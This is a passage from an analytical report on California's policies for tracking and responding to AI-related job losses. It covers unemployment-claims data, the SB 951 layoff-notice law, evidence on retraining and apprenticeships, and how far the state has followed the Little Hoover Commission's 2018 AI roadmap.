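Graduates who are never hired have no job to lose and usually haven't earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, so the tracker misses them. This is probably its most serious gap, because the decline found in the Stanford payroll study was among young workers. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, but explained in a footnote that this was unsurprising because young people are less likely to claim. The Governor of California announced this finding without the explanation. The tracker's public charts also leave out everyone aged 16 to 25 because the numbers are too noisy, although the downloadable data include them.

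Unemployment claims also miss self-employed and gig workers, people whose immigration status makes them ineligible, and anyone who quickly finds another job, even at lower pay. The claims can't show that a job's tasks have changed.

Both exposure scores are also limited to language models. If self-driving trucks displaced the long-distance drivers in the Berkeley study, the tracker would count them as workers with low exposure to AI. A wave of AI layoffs in trucking would make exposed occupations look safer by comparison. A rise in claims from highly exposed occupations also wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because the score describes the occupation, not why a particular person lost a job.

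### Asking employers to give the reason

Layoff notices could give that reason. California's version of the federal WARN Act requires an employer to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. Newsom's order gave the state's labor agency until November 17 to recommend changes that would make the law a better source of early warnings. No news of the recommendations had appeared by early December, but the order only requires the agency to give them to the Governor, so it may have finished without publishing them.

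The Legislature passed Senate Bill 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, on August 31, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of a mass layoff notice when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff. The notice must also list the number of jobs affected, their occupations and locations, the functions the employer will automate and the type of technology. The Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide count every quarter.

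The bill was originally much stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an early version would have required 90 days' notice before automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, and would have given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other openings. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Lawmakers removed all of these requirements. The final law leaves the existing thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Cost may have been a consideration. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) reports that EDD expected a broader version to cost it $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year.

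New York's experience suggests that employers may not report AI's role in layoffs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that New York began asking about AI in its layoff notices in 2025 and that no notice had cited it in the year since. Over the first eleven months of 2026, companies nationwide publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Some of those companies presumably had staff in New York, so it is hard to believe that AI caused none of the layoffs reported there. Executives may like to tell investors that AI is making the company leaner but be less willing to report it to the government. California's law may have the same problem, since the employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and saying yes means more paperwork and probably bad publicity.

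If employers comply, researchers could match the notices to unemployment claims, as Hyman and colleagues did for six companies, and learn what happens to people whose jobs AI really eliminated. It is less clear when the notices will start. Giella gives July 2027, but the law sets no such date, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them.

The notices won't cover small layoffs or positions that a company leaves empty. Lawmakers replaced the hiring notice in SB 951 with a requirement that EDD report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028 on how AI affects hiring across industries, occupations and regions. This is close to what the Commission asked for in Recommendation 9, more than nine years before that deadline. But the law lets EDD choose among four kinds of content, one of which is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without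 asking employers for information.

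## Retraining workers and preparing students

California could use better job data to identify which workers needed help. The Commission addressed providing that help in Recommendations 5 and 10.

In Recommendation 5, the Little Hoover Commission wanted the state, school districts, public universities, training providers and regional workforce bodies to write one plan together. The plan would widen access to computer science, revise related subjects such as statistics, psychology and engineering, and make ethics a core competency for anyone training in AI. The planners would ask companies what changes they expected and consult workers and their unions. Their short-term goal would be to work out the details of apprenticeships and other on-the-job training, starting with state government, which had more than 232,000 employees. In Recommendation 10, the Commission asked the Governor and Legislature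 to promote this kind of training for private and public employees whose jobs AI might displace or transform.

The two recommendations have no budget, deadline or agency in charge, and the Commission didn't specify how many people to train or for which occupations. It also didn't suggest any way to find out whether the training worked, a serious omission because many retraining programs hadn't raised people's earnings.

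The roadmap left much of the design open, in a list of ten questions for lawmakers. Some were about forecasting, such as how large the gap between workers' skills and new job requirements would be over 20 years. Others were policy choices, such as whether California should create a lifelong learning account that workers could spend on courses throughout their careers, and who would pay for it. The list also covered whether unemployment insurance should do more to support training, what employers and unions should contribute, and how training would reach remote areas. The closest thing to a learning account in Governor Newsom's May 2026 executive order is CalKIDS, an existing program that puts up to $1,500 into savings accounts for children's education and doesn't help mid-career workers.

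### Keeping benefits while training

Atkinson testified that unemployment was an ideal time to learn a new occupation, provided the person still had an income. Federal law already required states to let people in approved training collect unemployment insurance. But Atkinson said few states explained this adequately, and that many limited which courses qualified. He blamed unemployment offices' incentive to get people back to work quickly to keep costs and taxes down.

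Atkinson proposed that California notify everyone who filed an unemployment claim about training and financial aid, which a letter could do at very little cost. In a study he cited, unemployed workers who received this information were 40 percent more likely to enroll. If 10 of every 100 claimants would have enrolled anyway, a 40 percent increase adds four. The study's result is about enrollment, and some of those four might not finish the course or find a job. Atkinson also wanted the state to predict which claimants were likely to be out of work for a long time and send them to a counselor early. The state's new AI tracker could help with these predictions because it already matches claimants' last occupations to exposure scores.

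However, California paid at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits in 2018, normally for up to 26 weeks. That might support someone through a short course, but hardly through a two-year degree.

Atkinson also proposed better online portals where people could assess their skills and find training and jobs. He cited sites that the nonprofit Council for Adult and Experiential Learning had built for the petrochemical and financial industries. The main difficulty, though, is judging which courses are good. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) describes a federal voucher system with more than 75,000 programs and no comparable data on their performance. A portal that showed what earlier students went on to earn would be much more useful than one that only listed all the programs.

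The Commission repeated both of Atkinson's ideas in its discussion but included neither in its ten recommendations. This is a pity, because the notice to claimants was probably the cheapest and most practical training proposal it heard.

### How a registered apprenticeship works

An apprentice has a job from the first day. An employer, or a joint committee of employers and a union, sponsors the program, and a government agency approves its standards, which cover the skills to learn, the length of the program, the classroom instruction and a schedule of raises. A program normally includes at least 2,000 hours of supervised work (about a year of full-time employment) and often lasts several years. Apprentices usually spend around 144 hours a year in class. Those who finish receive a certificate that other employers in the trade recognize.

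In short retraining programs, workers usually train first and look for a job afterward. A laid-off clerk might use a voucher to take an unpaid 12-week course and then look for work. If local employers don't want the new skill, the clerk finds out only after finishing the course. An apprenticeship avoids this problem because it can't start until an employer has decided to hire.

The main weakness of apprenticeship as a response to automation is that employers take on apprentices when they need workers, so places become scarce in a recession, when many people lose their jobs at once. Starting pay may also be half the full rate, which is harder for a 50-year-old with a mortgage to accept than for a 20-year-old. The Commission wanted apprenticeships for people whose jobs AI would transform as well as for those it would displace, but someone who keeps their job and needs to learn new software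 probably needs a few days of paid training rather than a new trade.

### How well retraining works

Most of the American evidence comes from programs under the federal Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) and its predecessor. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. Pell Grants, the main federal grants for college students from low-income families, cost $25 billion.

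Randomized trials provide the best evidence, because chance decides who is offered training and the two groups should otherwise be alike. According to Jacobs and Canedy, the older trials found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings. The largest recent one, which the research firm Mathematica ran for the Labor Department, tested WIOA's predecessor on more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 areas. One group could receive counseling and money for training, and another could receive only counseling. After 30 months, the first group wasn't earning noticeably more than the second. But many in the second group had found training elsewhere, so the groups differed only somewhat in how much training they got, and the result doesn't show that training is worthless.

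Some training seems to work. In several randomized trials, programs that screened applicants, trained them for jobs in a specific local industry and helped them find work raised earnings by more than 10 percent. These programs were fairly small and chose people who seemed likely to succeed, so a state couldn't count on the same result if it enrolled everyone who lost a job.

The most relevant study for workers in jobs exposed to AI is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It used WIOA records from 2012 to 2023 and matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, or $5,880 more a year, which is roughly 15 percent of the $40,000 that the average trainee had earned before. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

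Highly exposed workers who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than those who pursued more general skills. In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for highly exposed workers had tripled, from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attributed most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations. This is some evidence against teaching everyone to work with AI, although programs that taught skills complementary to AI also contributed to the increase.

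These gains probably overstate what California would achieve by retraining many more people. Caseworkers decided who received training, and they may have picked people who would have done well anyway. In the 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues also kept only people with earnings in all six quarters they examined, three before the program and three after, which excluded anyone who trained and then stayed unemployed. Of about 1.67 million periods of training, 108,215 remained. The gains came mainly from the most recent years studied, when employers were short of workers, but hiring had stalled by November 2026.

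Jacobs and Canedy were more pessimistic. They scored participants from −1 to 1, with half the score depending on the change in wages and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. The study began with 23 million records, but only around 1 percent had the wage and occupation data needed for a score, and people who didn't find work were also missing. The score also measures an older kind of risk, that of doing routine work, so a filing clerk who became a copywriter would count as a success for leaving routine work despite moving into one of the occupations most exposed to language models.

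The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 percent of the participants Jacobs and Canedy studied received any training, and the rest mostly got help looking for a job. It isn't surprising that people who didn't learn a new occupation went back to their old one. Moving to less exposed work can pay well even if few people do it.

Jacobs and Canedy found the highest success rate among apprentices, which supports Recommendation 10. But employers choose their apprentices, so part of the advantage may come from whom they chose. In 2023–24, apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of WIOA training, and paid on-the-job training made up less than 10 percent.

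### What schools and colleges taught

In 2018 none of California's 114 community colleges offered an associate degree in AI, although most taught some computer science. The Little Hoover Commission also searched the college system's website for "artificial intelligence" and got no results, though this may partly reflect the website's search function. The commission saw an opportunity to add AI classes and degrees, and several colleges have since introduced AI certificates or associate degrees. According to the state's executive order, California has also made agreements with Nvidia, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft to expand AI literacy training at community colleges and the California State University. AI literacy is useful to many more students than an AI degree, but it is unlikely to qualify anyone for a new occupation.

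The Strong Workforce Program, which the Legislature created in 2016, pays for career courses at community colleges. Its first-year investments covered fields such as health, agriculture and clean energy, and the Commission complained that they didn't expressly identify technologies that use AI. This gap seems minor, because the program still exists and lets colleges and regional groups choose courses according to local demand, so a college can already use the money to teach AI. Given the evidence on where exposed workers gained most, a nursing course might help a displaced office worker more than an AI course.

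California's State Board of Education adopted its first computer science standards in September 2018. Under the high school standards on AI, students explain how systems such as search engines use it and write a simple AI program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. The Commission objected that the standards were mainly technical and omitted the ethics of AI. That was a little unfair, because another part of the standards has students evaluate the ethical and social effects of computing in general. But the standards don't require any school to offer a computer science class, so many students might learn neither the technical material nor the ethics.

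The Legislature later addressed the ethics gap through Assembly Bill 2876, which Newsom signed in 2024. The law directs the state's curriculum commission to consider adding AI literacy, including AI's limitations and ethical implications, when it next revises the frameworks for mathematics, science and history. This could reach far more students than a computer science elective, but it will take years because the state revises each framework only occasionally.

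The Commission also described plans for an online community college for working adults, for which Governor Brown's last budget had provided $120 million. It opened in October 2019 as Calbright College, offering free, self-paced courses. In 2021 the State Auditor reported that only 12 of the roughly 900 students who enrolled in the first year had graduated. The Assembly voted that year to close the college, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and Calbright has since grown to several thousand students. One of its first three courses was medical coding, the translation of doctors' notes into billing codes. That was a sensible choice in 2019, but language models are now well suited to the work, so a college that trains people for specific office jobs has to keep checking that those jobs still have openings.

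### What happened after the roadmap

The clearest sign of the roadmap's influence is Assembly Bill 594, which Assemblymember Rudy Salas introduced in 2019 but which never became law. The bill proposed a chief AI officer, who would have advised the state's Workforce Development Board on retraining. It also proposed an eight-member AI commission, including the Secretary of Labor and a representative of organized labor, which would have reported by January 2022 on how to educate students and workers, among other things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the roadmap at length in its analysis. The analysis also included a statement from Salas that cited the Commission's survey of state agencies and predicted the loss of 39 million jobs "and displacement of 23 percent of the workforce." The Commission had made the same mistake of counting one McKinsey finding as two,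 so Salas's office had almost certainly read the roadmap.

The roadmap's connection to the Future of Work Commission, which Newsom set up in 2019, is less clear. Senator Stern had proposed a similar body months before the roadmap came out. The commission's two leaders were James Manyika, the lead author of the McKinsey reports behind the roadmap's job estimates, and Mary Kay Henry, president of the Service Employees International Union. Their final report, in March 2021, was as much about low pay and weak benefits as about technology. It called for jobs for everyone who wanted to work and an end to working poverty, and preparing workers for technological change was one of its five priorities.

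The Little Hoover Commission's interest in retraining also seems to have faded. When it reviewed the roadmap in January 2021, it repeated its requests for an AI adviser, agency plans, an AI commission and better data on jobs at risk. Techwire's account of these requests includes neither apprenticeships nor the joint education plan. But the Commission's executive director said most of the 2018 recommendations remained important.

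In its second AI report, in December 2024, the Commission returned to training, but only for state employees, recommending that all of them receive basic instruction in AI. David Beier, who had led the 2018 study, warned against dividing the world between people who understood the technology and people who had never had the chance to learn it, according to Government Technology's *California Employees Should All Get AI Training*. Brian Justie of the UCLA Labor Center called the proposal "divorced from reality" and said that government use of AI could eliminate jobs. Basic training can help employees notice a chatbot's errors, but it doesn't protect their jobs if their department needs fewer people.

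The state had already started such training in July 2024, five months before the second report, when its human resources department, CalHR, released courses for state employees generally. The state's nine-week course for technology staff in 2018 had not expressly covered AI. CalHR's *California Launches GenAI Training for State Employees* (2024) describes the new courses and credits Newsom's executive order on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. A follow-up, the California Government Operations Agency's *Supporting a GenAI ready State Workforce* (2025), gave departments criteria for evaluating their efforts. The roadmap had asked for training in state government, but the sudden spread of chatbots is a more likely reason for it.

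The May 2026 executive order comes closest to Recommendations 5 and 10, and unlike the roadmap it names agencies and sets deadlines. The state's labor agency had until October 15 to review whether training programs served their purpose and were aimed at growing industries, and to study how union contracts dealt with AI. It had until November 17 to give the Governor ideas for connecting unemployed people with training, including through Workforce Pell, new federal grants for short job-training courses. The order also directs EDD to write a guide for local workforce boards on helping people who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations. It only asks colleges, several of which the Governor doesn't control, to consider more on-the-job training.

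This is a better division of responsibility than the Commission proposed. But most of the training provisions call for reviews and advice, and the order provides no new training money and sets no target for how many people to train. It also doesn't mention the roadmap, and after the release of ChatGPT, a governor had plenty of other reasons to worry about AI and jobs.

### What 250,000 apprenticeships means

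The executive order says Newsom's administration has supported more than 674,000 "earn-and-learn" opportunities, including over 250,000 registered apprenticeships. It doesn't define "supported" or state the period these figures cover. California has had roughly 90,000 active apprentices at a time in recent years, so 250,000 is most likely a running total since Newsom took office in 2019. The other 424,000 or so opportunities were other kinds of paid training.

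Before rounding, the low end of the roadmap's range of possible job losses was 939,180. The apprenticeship figure of 250,000 is about 27 percent of that, but this percentage does not measure how well California has prepared. The Commission's estimate was poor because it treated a share of occupations as a share of jobs, and it gave no date for the losses. The apprenticeship figure probably counts people who started, and nationally fewer than half of apprentices finish. If half of California's apprentices finished, the number would fall to 125,000, or 13 percent of the estimated losses.

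Most of the apprentices also hadn't lost a job to AI or anything else. California's programs are mainly in construction and firefighting, and many entrants are young workers starting a career. Those occupations are fairly safe from AI, but few laid-off customer service representatives are likely to become firefighters.

The roadmap probably contributed little to the growth in apprenticeships either. Newsom promised 500,000 of them by 2029 during his 2018 campaign, before the Commission published its report, and Brown's last budget already funded apprenticeships in new industries. To judge whether apprenticeships are helping workers displaced by automation, the state would need to know how many people entered them after losing an AI-exposed job, how many finished, and what they earned afterward. EDD has the unemployment claims and wage records, and the state registers the apprentices, so the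 state could probably find this out without another survey.
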